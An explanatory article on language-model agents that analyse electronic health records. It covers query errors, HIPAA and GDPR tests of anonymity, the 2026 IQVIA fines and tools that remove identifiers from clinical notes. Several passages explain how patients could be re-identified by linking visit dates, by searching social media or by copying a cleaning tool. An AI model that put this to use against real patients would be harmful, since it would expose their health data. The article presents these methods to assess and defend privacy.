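# Language-model agents that analyse electronic health records: patient privacy and clinical reliability

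## What an agent does with a patient database

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital or clinic's digital file on a patient, containing diagnoses, test results, prescriptions, visits and staff notes. Searching many of these files used to require a programmer or a lot of reading. Language-model agents remove much of that work. An agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that works in steps. It calls a tool such as a database, reads the result and chooses the next call. Given a question in plain English, it can gather one patient's history from dozens of tables and report the patient's past or present health.

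An agent's ability to analyse patient records raises the questions of whether removing patients' names still protects their privacy when the agent can combine everything else in the records, and whether its statements about a patient are correct often enough to use.

### What the records contain

Most of an EHR database consists of tables in which each row records one event. A patient number links the row to a person, and often a second number links it to one hospital stay. Diagnoses appear as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), where E11.9 stands for type 2 diabetes without complications. Laboratory rows hold a value, a unit and a time. Prescription rows show what a doctor ordered. The patient may have received something different, so hospitals that scan a barcode at the bedside keep a separate table of doses given. The database also contains free-text notes, such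 as discharge summaries and radiology reports, which often include the reasoning that the codes leave out.

Programmers get rows out of tables with SQL (Structured Query Language). An SQL query names the tables, specifies how to join them and sets conditions on the rows to return.

Hospitals arrange their tables differently, and two common formats reduce the confusion. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is for exchanging records between systems. The standards body HL7 maintains it and builds it from "resources", which are small standard packages for things like a patient, a diagnosis or a medication. Software can request these over the web. A sample request from EMBS, an engineering society for medicine and biology, consists of a server address, a resource type (diagnoses) and the code 73211009, which means diabetes in the SNOMED CT vocabulary. The server returns every patient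 with that diagnosis. OMOP is for research, and institutions that use it convert their whole database into the same set of tables. OHDSI's *The Common Data Model* calls the design "person-centric" because every table of clinical events links to a table of persons. Putting one person's records in date order gives a patient timeline.

Much of the research on these agents relies on a single dataset, MIMIC-IV, from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022, with 546,028 hospital stays. A companion collection holds 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients, according to *MTDiag* (2026), a diagnostic test set that draws on it. The makers deliberately left the data uncleaned, including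 implausible values, to keep it like real hospital data. But it covers only one hospital's patients, all ill enough to need urgent care, and looks quite different from a family doctor's records.

Before releasing the MIMIC-IV database, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues removed the 18 kinds of identifier listed in HIPAA, the US health-privacy law (*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, 2023). They replaced patient numbers with random ones and put three underscores wherever their software found a name or similar detail in a note. They also moved all of a patient's dates by the same random offset, into the years 2100 to 2200, so two blood tests taken four hours apart stay four hours apart. Researchers who want the data must take a training course and sign an agreement not to try to re-identify patients.

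Patient records can be de-identified, pseudonymised or anonymous, and these terms are easy to confuse. De-identified records have had a listed set of identifiers removed under a rule such as HIPAA's. Pseudonymised records have a code in place of a name, so a reader can still follow one person through them and perhaps work out who it is. Under EU law, records are anonymous if nobody can relate them to an identifiable person by means they are reasonably likely to use. MIMIC-IV is de-identified, but whether it is also anonymous is a separate and harder legal question.

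### One question, step by step

Patient 417, an invented example in a database laid out like MIMIC-IV, is a 61-year-old woman. She came in through the emergency department with an inflamed gallbladder on 3 March 2154 (dates are shifted), had it removed on 5 March and went home on 10 March. A user types, "Did this patient have diabetes before the operation?"

The agent has to decide what the words in a question mean. "Have diabetes" might mean that a doctor has diagnosed the disease, or that the patient has it whether or not anyone has noticed. The software doesn't flag a wrong guess. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system through which a language model queries MIMIC-IV. One test asked for the number of current patients aged 60 or above. Claude Sonnet 4 counted everyone without a date of death and answered 44. The correct answer was one, because "current" meant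 still in hospital. In a working hospital, the question itself also puts privacy at stake, because it contains a name or record number and is sent to wherever the model runs.

Next the agent inspects the tables. It calls a tool that lists their names and columns, and it may print a few sample rows to see what the values look like. Those rows contain other patients' data, which isn't needed to answer the question. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a test of database agents, found that many models wrote SQL without inspecting the tables because they had memorised MIMIC-IV's layout, so the test uses renamed tables. Good results on the original layout may therefore overstate how well a model would perform on a hospital's own database.

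Then it writes a query, perhaps this one:

```sql
SELECT a.admittime, d.icd_code
FROM diagnoses_icd d
JOIN admissions a ON a.hadm_id = d.hadm_id
WHERE d.icd_code LIKE 'E11%'
  AND d.subject_id = 417;
```

This query finds every type 2 diabetes code for patient 417, with the start date of the stay it belongs to. It searches only for E11, a code from ICD-10, the version that US hospitals adopted in October 2015. In the older ICD-9, diabetes codes begin with 250. MIMIC's *d_icd_diagnoses* table lists both versions, so the query would miss a diagnosis coded in ICD-9 during an earlier stay. Al Attrach and colleagues saw a related error when a smaller model, gpt-oss-20B, used a general obesity code because it had not found the exact code for the body-mass range in the question. The last line of the query matters for privacy because, without it, the database returns the same information for every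 patient with type 2 diabetes.

The result is one row, with code E11.9 and a stay beginning 3 March. This does not justify answering yes, even though the stay began before the operation on 5 March. According to the MIMIC documentation, trained coders assign diagnoses for billing at discharge, after reading the signed notes, and the diagnosis table has no date column. The code would be the same whether she had lived with diabetes for twenty years or the ward had discovered it the day after surgery. Ramadan et al. (2025) describe the same fault in software that predicts deaths in hospital, where a model that receives codes from the end of a stay as if they were available at the start appears far more accurate than it is. Test databases can hide this problem. Al Attrach and colleagues print a sample query that compares the time of a diagnosis with the time of a prescription, which works only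 because the benchmark's copy of the diagnosis table has a time column that the original lacks.

A better agent tries again. *EHR-Complex* by Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), a test on the full MIMIC-IV database, gives an agent up to 50 turns. In each turn, the agent can run one piece of SQL or Python and see the result. For patient 417, a search for the older codes returns nothing, but the laboratory table contains an HbA1c of 6.8% from an outpatient test on 12 November 2153, sixteen weeks before the operation. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over about three months, and 6.5% is the usual threshold for diabetes. The prescriptions show insulin from 6 March and no earlier diabetes drug. The insulin is weak evidence of diabetes, since surgery can raise blood sugar in people without the disease and hospitals treat it.

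This loop repairs only mistakes that trigger a visible problem, such as the error message from a misspelt column name. A query that runs but answers a slightly different question returns normal-looking results, and Al Attrach and colleagues warn that users without expertise will find such errors hard to detect. Qiao and colleagues analysed more than 3,800 failed runs and found that the main causes were faulty SQL logic, failed searches for medical codes and misread questions. Every retry also adds more of the patient's record to the text that the model works from, and if the model runs on an outside company's servers, that text is sent there. The model can instead run locally. Al Attrach and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20B on a laptop, and Griot et al., in *Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records*, describe an assistant that runs entirely inside a hospital's own network.

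The agent now opens the notes. The discharge summary lists "borderline sugars, diet advised" under past history and a mother with type 2 diabetes under family history. A plain search for the word "diabetes" would match the mother's diagnosis. Notes are also where identifying details are most easily missed, such as a relative's name, an unusual job or an accident that made the local news. Johnson and colleagues deleted the Social History and Discharge Instructions sections from every discharge summary in MIMIC-IV because these sections carried a higher risk of re-identification than the rest.

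In order, the events are a raised HbA1c in November, admission on 3 March, an operation on 5 March, insulin from 6 March, and discharge and a diagnosis code on or after 10 March. One misplaced entry can reverse the answer. In the M3 tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had to calculate the change between a patient's last two blood pressure readings. It used the first reading instead of the last and reported a rise of 8 mmHg, when the pressure had fallen by 9 mmHg. The timeline may also be incomplete, because this hospital's tables would not include tablets from a family doctor.

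The timeline also reveals more about the patient than anything else the agent has produced. It contains no direct identifiers, which are details that name a person by themselves. Her age, the operation and the exact gaps between events are indirect identifiers, which each fit many people but may identify one person when combined. Shifting the dates does not help much here because it preserves the gaps, which researchers need.

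A fair answer is that the patient probably has diabetes but has not been diagnosed, based on one test in the diabetic range, which doctors would normally repeat. This is an inferred health status, a statement about the patient that the agent derives and that no single record contains. A bare "yes" based on the billing code would be nearly right for a bad reason, and a "no" would be defensible if the user meant a recorded diagnosis. Grading only the final "yes" or "no" is therefore a poor test of whether the agent can do the job. The answer is also new health information about a real woman. If someone pastes it into her notes without the "probably", the next agent to open them will retrieve it as fact.

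### Who asks, and about whom

The risks depend on who is asking. When a clinician asks about a patient in the next room, the main risks are that the agent opens charts the clinician isn't allowed to see and that a wrong answer influences a treatment decision. Re-identification is of little concern because the clinician already knows who the patient is.

Hospitals can now buy a ready-made product for this use. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI connected ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical organisations, to the EHR system Epic. Epic holds data on more than 325 million patients, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Brings Epic Health Records to ChatGPT for Clinicians*. OpenAI's announcement, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), gives example questions, such as what has changed since a patient's last visit, and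 OpenAI says the answers will refer back to the supporting parts of the chart. One of the seven launch partners named, UCSF Health, calls itself a pilot partner and is still validating the tool with frontline staff.

OpenAI's help page *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes a read-only connection through FHIR, which cannot change a record, place an order or message a patient. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account, and ChatGPT can retrieve notes, medications, conditions, visits and laboratory results only for patients whose charts that account can already open. Individual OpenAI accounts cannot use the connection. A hospital also needs a business associate agreement, the contract that HIPAA requires before an outside company handles patient information. OpenAI warns that switching on the plugin does not by itself bring every product under that contract.

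In OpenAI's own evaluation, physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe, across 4,363 ratings and 27 kinds of task. The lowest figure was 97.9%, for reviewing medication history and safety, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026). A safe response can still be wrong, and the announcement gives no accuracy figure for answers from patients' charts. Its only accuracy figure, more than 93% of answers "good" or better, is for answers from public sources such as drug labels and insurance rules.

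Stanford's hospitals have used their own similar tool, ChatEHR, since September 2025. Unlike in the example, ordinary software fetches the patient's record and passes it to the model as text. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, report 1,075 trained users and 23,000 sessions in the first three months. More than half of the sessions drew on records from other institutions. The researchers also estimated that summaries in real use contained an average of 0.73 statements with no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. In the pilot, mistakes in the order of events were among the most common errors.

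A researcher using a tool like M3 studies de-identified records rather than treating a patient, has promised not to identify anyone, and usually wants a statistic, such as how many people had diabetes before gallbladder surgery and whether they stayed in hospital longer. This requires a cohort, a set of patients selected by stated criteria, and the agent must repeat the reasoning about patient 417 for thousands of people in a single query. If it treats billing codes as though they had dates, the mistake affects every row, but the total still looks normal. M3 shows the SQL next to the answer, so a user who reads SQL can check the query.

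In screening, staff set a question once and software applies it to many charts on a schedule, without anyone asking about a particular patient. One of Stanford's seven automations looks for patients who could move to a less intensive unit, which saves staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day by hand. Another looks for infections after surgery. Shah and colleagues set it to miss as few infections as possible, with a target that reviewers confirm 10% of the cases it flags, so the hospital expects nine false alarms for every real infection flagged. A trained reviewer checks the flagged cases. The software also reads the charts of patients it doesn't flag, but the screening process doesn't give those patients a second review.

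## Deciding whether the records are anonymous

Privacy law clearly applies when a clinician's agent reads named charts. A research copy from which the hospital has removed the names is a harder case, because the legal duties depend on whether the copy still counts as information about identifiable people. Whoever approves an agent for that copy has to know whether it does. The US and the EU test this differently, and a dataset can pass the US test but fail the EU one.

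### The two US routes

HIPAA's privacy rule stops covering health records once a hospital has de-identified them, and it offers two ways of doing so.

Safe Harbor is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, for the patient and for the patient's relatives, employers and household members. The list includes names, phone numbers, social security numbers, record numbers and full-face photographs. It also includes any date about the patient more exact than a year, any age over 89, and any area smaller than a state, although the hospital may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last item covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify a patient from what remains, but it doesn't have to test for this.

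Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training must instead conclude that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, using the data alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. The rule does not define "very small" numerically. This route can preserve details that Safe Harbor removes, such as exact dates, if the expert can justify keeping them. An agent building a timeline from dates cut to the year could not tell whether a patient received insulin before or after an operation in the same year.

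The rule also lets a hospital give each patient a code to keep that person's rows together. The hospital must not derive the code from the patient's details or reveal how to reverse it. It can use a random number, but generally not one calculated from a social security number.

### The EU test

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. It has no checklist for deciding whether someone is identifiable, so the holder of the data must consider all the means of identification "reasonably likely to be used" by itself or by anyone else, taking into account the cost, the time and the technology available. If no such means exist, the GDPR does not apply.

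Regulators break this down into three risks, which the EU's data protection authorities set out in a joint opinion in 2014:

- **Singling out** means isolating one person's record, with or without a name. If only one 61-year-old woman in a dataset had her gallbladder removed two days after an emergency admission, anyone who knows those facts can find her.
- **Linkability** means connecting two records about the same person, such as her hospital stay and a pharmacy's record of her insulin.
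- **Inference** means deducing something new about a person. If all eight women of her age and area in the dataset have diabetes, a neighbour can learn that she has it without knowing which row is hers.

Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them. On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that pseudonymised data may fall outside data protection law for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. The case involved the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. The SRB had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key. Because the SRB held the key, the comments were still personal data in its hands, and it had to tell people at the outset who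 would receive them.

ActuIA's *The CNIL Fines IQVIA €5 Million* concludes that two parts of one data chain can fall under different rules. For example, coded records that a hospital sends to an outside company might not be personal data for that company, but the hospital would still have all its duties towards the patients.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. One aim was to reform how the definition treats pseudonymised data, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The member states' draft of February 2026 deleted the new definition. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion in its *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) because it removed an approach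 centred on whoever holds the data.

The member states agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that it keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. The member states still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and Muna Turki, writing on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page on 17 November, still described the GDPR changes as planned. The existing definition therefore still applies.

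### Why a long history defeats k-anonymity

K-anonymity is a common measure of how easily a patient can be singled out. An analyst chooses the indirect identifiers that an outsider might know, such as birth year, sex and area. The dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of those values in it belongs to at least k patients. If k is 5, a search for women in a particular area who were born in 1965 finds either nobody or at least five people. The analyst can raise k by making the values coarser, for example by grouping birth years into five-year bands, or by deleting unusual rows.

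Whether the records count as anonymous depends on which identifiers the analyst includes. If a database holds one million patients, spread evenly over 80 birth years, 2 sexes and 50 areas, there are 80 × 2 × 50 = 8,000 combinations, with 125 patients in each. A colleague or neighbour who also knows the weeks in which a patient went to hospital could narrow that group further.

| What the searcher knows | Calculation | Expected matches |
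|---|---|---|
| Birth year, sex and area | 1,000,000 ÷ 8,000 | 125 |
| Also the week of one visit | 125 ÷ 52 | about 2.4 |
| Also the week of a second visit | 2.4 ÷ 52 | about 0.05 |

A figure below one is best read as the average number of other people who would match by chance, since the patient always matches. In about 95 cases out of 100, nobody else would match, and the searcher would have the right record. Including the visits would lower a dataset's k from 125 to 1.

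The calculation assumes that patients are spread evenly over the combinations and that each has one first and one second visit in a known year. It also assumes that each visit is equally likely to fall in any week, regardless of the other visit and of the patient's age, sex and area. Real patients don't fit these assumptions. A 95-year-old man in a small area may be unique before the searcher knows about any visit. A check-up two weeks after an operation adds little information, because many people who had the operation that week will have had the same check-up. Each known week also narrows the search less when patients visit often. If every patient came in six different weeks of the year, one known week would leave about 14 candidates on average, two would leave 1.4 and three would leave 0.1. The searcher would then need one more fact, and a long record contains many.

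Coarser dates don't solve the problem. Under the original assumptions, recording only the quarter of each visit leaves about 31 candidates for someone who knows about one visit, 8 for two visits and 2 for three. It also prevents the agent from putting events in order. MIMIC-IV's shifted dates hide the calendar week but preserve the time between visits, so someone who knows about two visits can search by the gap between them, and someone who knows about three can search by two gaps.

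### The French decision

In two decisions from 2026, regulators applied these tests to real patient histories. Both decisions concern subsidiaries of IQVIA, a US-listed company that analyses health data and runs studies for drug makers.

On 26 May 2026, France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined the French subsidiary 5 million euros over two databases. One, LRX, held prescription data from about 14,000 pharmacies. The other, EMR, held data from several thousand doctors, including diagnoses, symptoms, weight, number of children and sick leave, according to CNIL's *Health data* (2026).

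Neither database was supposed to contain names. For LRX, software in the pharmacy used a hash function to turn a patient's national health insurance identifier into a code. A hash function is a calculation that always gives the same output for the same input and is hard to reverse. Two outside organisations then transformed the code again before the record reached IQVIA (PPC Land, 2026). The final code was unreadable, but it still connected all of a patient's prescriptions. In its promotional material, IQVIA described 20 million patients tracked over time.

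LRX also recorded each patient's birth year, sex and location, which was given as a cluster of nine pharmacies. About 4,000 pharmacies had opted out, leaving 10,000, which would make roughly 1,100 clusters. If 20 million patients were spread evenly, each combination of birth year, sex and cluster would contain about 114 of them. That is close to the invented example above, even without taking prescriptions into account.

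IQVIA did not at first dispute that these were personal data. It had applied for CNIL's authorisation on that basis, and its notice for pharmacies described LRX as a warehouse of pseudonymised data, though one that did not allow patients to be identified. In October 2025, a month after the SRB judgment, IQVIA began to argue that the data were anonymous because it could not re-identify patients except by impractical or unlawful means.

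CNIL's sanctions panel rejected the comparison with Deloitte. IQVIA had designed the whole process, from the pharmacy software to the final code, so it did not simply receive data that someone else had coded.

The rapporteur, who investigates a case and presents it to the panel, also demonstrated that patients could be re-identified. The rapporteur had searched open Facebook groups for people with rare diseases. According to PPC Land, a group for spinal muscular atrophy contained names, treatment dates, places of care and prescriptions, which were enough to identify a specific patient in LRX within minutes, using an ordinary internet connection.

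This is strong evidence that someone could be identified, though it is a poor guide to how many people could be. A patient with a rare disease who has posted about their treatment is much easier to find than someone taking common blood pressure tablets. The panel did not need to estimate the number, because it held that the whole dataset is personal data if even one person in it can be identified by reasonable means. *First Sanction Against a Health Data Warehouse Controller*, a commentary by the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys, identifies three deciding factors: the unique code for each patient, the depth of the data, and the possibility of combining it with public information such as social media posts.

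CNIL also found that IQVIA had broken the conditions of its authorisations, one of which was regular analysis of access logs, the records of who looked at what. IQVIA's system detected technical anomalies, and staff checked once a month that only authorised people were connecting. Neither measure would have flagged the panel's example of an authorised employee who reconstructed a relative's treatment history. This finding concerned security, not the definition of anonymity, but a company that doesn't check what its users look up has a weak basis for arguing that none of them is likely to identify a patient. IQVIA told CNIL in March 2026 that it had added audit trails and automatic alerts.

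According to PPC Land, IQVIA had two months to appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, so the deadline fell around the end of July 2026. In February 2026, that court had upheld an earlier CNIL decision on similar data, which suggests that an appeal on this point would be difficult.

### The Italian decision

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, reached the same conclusion on 23 September 2026 and fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary 7 million euros. The database covered about one million patients of 800 family doctors, according to *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

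The records came from the doctors' practice software. IQVIA commissioned an add-on that extracted and sent them, and in return paid for each doctor's software subscription (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*). IQVIA then used the database for studies that drug companies requested, and gave the companies the results as aggregated reports. The doctors stopped sending data in 2023, but IQVIA kept using what it had.

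IQVIA argued that the patient code was a meaningless string. The Garante answered that hashing makes an identifier unreadable but leaves the record behind it just as unique. IQVIA also produced a k-anonymity assessment with a final risk value of 3, which it described as low. The Garante replied that k-anonymity covers only some of the attributes and can leave a risk of singling someone out (Hennis, 2026, *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data*). The calculation above shows this weakness, since taking the visits into account reduced 125 candidates to one. IQVIA had also commissioned the assessment from a company in its own group, so it was not independent.

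The company also argued that it was only a technological, financial and operational partner in a project led by the doctors' professional society. The Garante examined what each party had done. Hennis reports that IQVIA had chosen the extraction tool and paid the software vendor, and that it owned the resulting database and used it for its commercial work. This made IQVIA responsible from the moment the data left the surgery. It also undermined the argument from SRB because, as in France, a company that had designed the whole process could not claim to be just a recipient at the end of it.

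The Garante had taken a strict view of patient codes before. In an earlier case involving a company called THIN, an outside firm had tried to re-identify patients, and any data that proved risky were discarded. The authority still found that the data were not anonymous, because one code linked each patient's information. Mondaq's *Did I Really Anonymize That Data* calls that decision controversial and points out that the holder could not really know who the patient was. The objection has some force, because the GDPR treats singling out as a means of identifying someone, which is not quite the same as having identified them. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, describes identifiability as "foundational yet contentious" in EU law. The French demonstration makes the strict view easier to defend for detailed health records, because it went from a single row to a name.

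Part of the Italian case did not depend on how identifiability is defined. Doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields, the add-on had not removed them, and IQVIA had not checked. The database contained direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, roughly one in 300, with health information for about 3,080 of them. Records containing these identifiers would also have failed Safe Harbor.

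To continue, IQVIA must find a proper legal basis, inform patients and assess the risks within the 120 days the Garante gave it. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the records independently of IQVIA, under safeguards the Garante has specified. Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026) reports that the company reserved the right to appeal in its response of 2 October. Anyone citing either decision in an approval should first check whether a court has changed it.

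### How one dataset gets two answers

US researchers can treat MIMIC-IV as de-identified under HIPAA, but by the French and Italian regulators' reasoning it could well be pseudonymised and therefore personal data. The dataset keeps one number per patient across all their hospital stays, along with exact intervals between events and a detailed medical history. Both regulators relied on very similar features.

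US and EU law set different thresholds. A US hospital that follows Safe Harbor must remove listed details, but it may keep a rare combination of permitted details unless it actually knows that the combination identifies someone. If the hospital relies on an expert instead, the expert may accept a very small risk of identification. CNIL's panel, applying EU law, accepted no such risk once it had found one identifiable patient. The US expert considers whether the anticipated recipient could identify a patient, while the EU test covers anyone reasonably likely to try.

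The GDPR applies to organisations established in the EU wherever the patients live, so a university in Milan that downloads MIMIC-IV has to decide for itself whether the records are anonymous. It would have a better case for anonymity than IQVIA had, because it did not design the de-identification, has no key, and has signed an agreement not to identify anyone. After SRB, those facts might put the data outside the GDPR for that university, even if the data remain personal for someone else.

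If the data turn out to be personal, the university can still use them, but it needs a legal basis, suitable information for patients, a retention period, security measures and, for large-scale health data, usually an impact assessment. IQVIA's Italian subsidiary had not put these in place properly, so its mistake about anonymity led to several other breaches.

### What changes with an agent

Adding an agent can change whether records count as anonymous, even if the records stay the same, because the EU test depends partly on the time and technology needed to identify someone. CNIL's rapporteur found one patient by searching Facebook. An agent with access to both the database and the web could attempt the same for thousands of patients at little cost. Researchers have begun to measure how often such attempts succeed, mostly using data other than patient records.

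Whether the records are anonymous depends more on the agent's tools than on which model it uses. If the university in Milan runs an agent on an isolated server with only MIMIC-IV to search, its argument from SRB is largely unchanged. If it adds web search, it gains a new way to identify patients. The risk of identification is greater still if a hospital connects an agent to both a coded research database and its named charts, because the agent may be able to match the two without access to the key.

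An agent can also weaken protections that depend on separate codes. In IQVIA's EMR database, a patient had a different code for each doctor, so the codes alone could not connect one person's records across practices. An agent might still connect them by comparing their contents, since two records with the same birth year, sex, rare diagnosis and vaccination dates probably belong to one person. Agents make this kind of comparison easy, and the linked records would form a longer timeline with more facts that an outsider could recognise.

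In the US, the effect of adding an agent with web search depends on how the hospital de-identified the records. If an expert judged the risk only for a few statisticians on a closed system, the hospital should ask for a new determination before it switches the agent on. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers stays the same whatever software the hospital uses, but its actual-knowledge condition could still matter. According to US government guidance, general reports that re-identification is possible do not amount to actual knowledge. However, a hospital whose own test finds a named patient in its dataset would struggle to deny such knowledge.

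The agent's answers need the same scrutiny as the records. If patient 417's file is personal data, so is the agent's conclusion that she probably has diabetes. The agent opened her free-text notes to reach that conclusion. In the Italian database, names, tax codes and addresses had gone unnoticed in this kind of text.

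## Removing identifiers from clinical notes

Hospital staff can de-identify most of a table by deleting the name column and replacing the patient numbers. In notes, a surname may appear in a greeting, in the middle of a sentence and again in a footer, perhaps misspelled, and "May" could be a patient's name or a month. Software has to find each identifier before it can remove it, a step that IQVIA's Italian add-on left out.

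The identifiers that software has to find also vary from place to place. Casey, Dunbar and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned*, compared notes at three Scottish secure research environments, where approved users analyse records and only checked results leave. Labellers marked 6,171 first and last names in 2,000 discharge summaries at one site. Based on a sample, another site had an estimated 31,000 or so in the same number of summaries. The first site's software removes many of the details that normally appear in page headers and footers. The labellers also disagreed about whether to mark wards named after doctors, and whether "the police found the patient" mentions an occupation that matters for privacy.

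### Recall and precision

Recall is the share of identifiers that a tool finds, and precision is the share of the passages it marks that are identifiers. If some notes contain 100 identifiers and a tool marks 120 passages, 95 of them correctly, its recall is 95% and its precision is 95 ÷ 120, or about 79%. The tool leaves five identifiers in the text and removes 25 harmless passages. Some researchers combine the two measures into one score, F1, which is low if either measure is low.

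Recall matters more than precision in removing identifiers from clinical notes. A wrong deletion makes a note less useful, but a missed identifier can expose a patient, and the hospital cannot take the note back once other people have copies.

A tool with 99% recall still misses 50,000 of the five million identifiers in one million notes with five identifiers each. An agent that reads all of a patient's notes is more likely to encounter a missed identifier than one that reads a single note. If misses are independent, the chance that a single note contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. For a patient with 20 notes, and therefore 100 identifiers, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real misses probably cluster, because a tool that overlooks an unusual surname once will often overlook it again. Clustering would expose fewer patients but leave more identifiers in each affected patient's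 notes.

Most of the 50,000 might not name a patient. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,650 radiology and pathology reports from a UK hospital group. The reports contained 6,901 names, of which 6,870 belonged to health professionals. Casey and colleagues' labellers said that discharge summaries contain more patients' names.

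### Finding the identifiers

The simplest tools use rules and dictionaries. A rule matches a pattern, such as the digits in a phone number, and a dictionary lists names and places. Staff can inspect both, but neither catches an identifier in an unexpected form. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) tested a set of rules on 100 notes from the children's cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. The notes held 5,322 identifiers, or about 53 per note, which is ten times the number assumed above. The rules found 57% of them, with 96% precision.

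A trained detector learns from notes in which people have marked the identifiers. It uses the surrounding words, so it can recognise a surname after "Dr" even if no dictionary contains that surname. But it may do badly on notes unlike the ones it learned from. In *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026), a detector trained on Stanford notes found 79% of the hospital names in other Stanford notes but only 39% in an older collection from elsewhere. Performance can also drop at a single hospital over time. Casey and colleagues found that a commercial tool's F1 for dates and patient numbers had fallen to 80% after the format of the records changed. The target when the tool was introduced was more than 95%.

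A language model can remove identifiers by following written instructions, without a large set of labelled notes. If the hospital runs the model locally, the notes stay within the hospital, but the models that fit on local machines are usually smaller. Kuo and colleagues found that small models from 2024 often deleted diagnoses, and one of them, Gemma-7B, added invented medical history. As a compromise, Posada and colleagues had a cloud model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label about 13,000 notes and used the results to train a small local detector. Averaged over nine kinds of identifier, the detector's recall was 81%, compared with 90% for the cloud model.

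Many systems combine methods. *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (2020) describes TiDE, a Stanford system that uses both patterns and a trained detector. The safest way to combine detectors is to remove everything that any of them marks. This raises recall when the detectors miss different things, but it also removes all the text that any detector marks by mistake.

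### Deleting or replacing

Once the software has found a name, it can delete it, replace it with a marker such as "[NAME]", or substitute a realistic invented name, a method specialists call "hiding in plain sight". Markers make any missed name conspicuous. If a letter contains nine markers and one "Anna Weber", Anna Weber is almost certainly real, but a reader couldn't easily pick out her name among nine invented ones.

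Replacing identifiers with realistic substitutes works better against people than against software. According to *BRATsynthetic* (2022), the substitutes can stop human readers from spotting about 70% of the identifiers that a tool missed, but an attack using machine learning could expose about two-thirds of them. In one such attack, the attacker trains a copy of the cleaning tool. The copy tends to miss the same identifiers as the original, so any name in the cleaned notes that the copy overlooks is probably real. Stanford's team considered this attack unlikely in 2020 because the attacker would have to break into its data centre, label the identifiers and train a matching model. Language models have since made the labelling much cheaper.

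The method also fails if the substitutes look artificial. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, ran 11 detectors on public and synthetic texts before and after their company's product had replaced identifiers. The detectors found 75.9% of the originals and 74.7% of the substitutes, so the two looked much alike to software. But they found only 59.3% of the identifiers the product had missed. Different tools evidently tend to miss some of the same identifiers, which helps an attacker who copies the tool and limits what a hospital gains by adding more detectors.

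An agent may report an invented substitute as a fact about the patient. When Bao and colleagues replaced ages at random, models became 14 to 23 percentage points worse at identifying a patient's age group. Posada and colleagues avoided this by leaving ages up to 89 unchanged. They also shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, as in MIMIC-IV, but by only 3 to 90 days.

### What the 2026 tests found

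Palacios and colleagues tested eight language models on the Texas notes, using a cloud service under a HIPAA contract. With a prompt listing HIPAA's 18 categories, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 96% of the identifiers. TiDE found 76%, though it ran without its usual list of each patient's known details. Of the 211 identifiers Claude missed, 61 were local terms, such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of one of its buildings. When the researchers added such terms to the prompt, those 61 misses fell to 13, but precision dropped from 88% to 81%. It rose to 83% when they also gave examples of text to leave alone.

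Some of the apparent false alarms were correct. An expert checked 49 of the 414 passages that the models had marked but the human labellers had not, and all 49 were real identifiers. The team then relabelled the ten notes with the most disagreement, adding 227 identifiers. On those notes, the original prompt's recall fell from 97% to 85% because the new labels included identifiers it had missed, while the prompt with local terms and examples reached 98%. Other hospitals may gain less, since the researchers wrote that prompt after studying mistakes in the same 100 notes. But incomplete labels are a problem for any such test, because an identifier that both the tool and the labellers miss isn't counted as an error.

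*A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, November 2026) compared combinations of tools that run on one workstation with five existing open tools. The most cautious combination removes anything marked by rules, a trained detector or a local language model, Gemma 4. On nursing notes, it missed 10 of 889 identifiers, a recall of 98.9%, but its precision was only 54%. Without the trained detector, recall was 96.5% and precision 83%. An older rule-based tool, deid, had a recall of 97.3%, helped by lists that its makers had built from these same notes.

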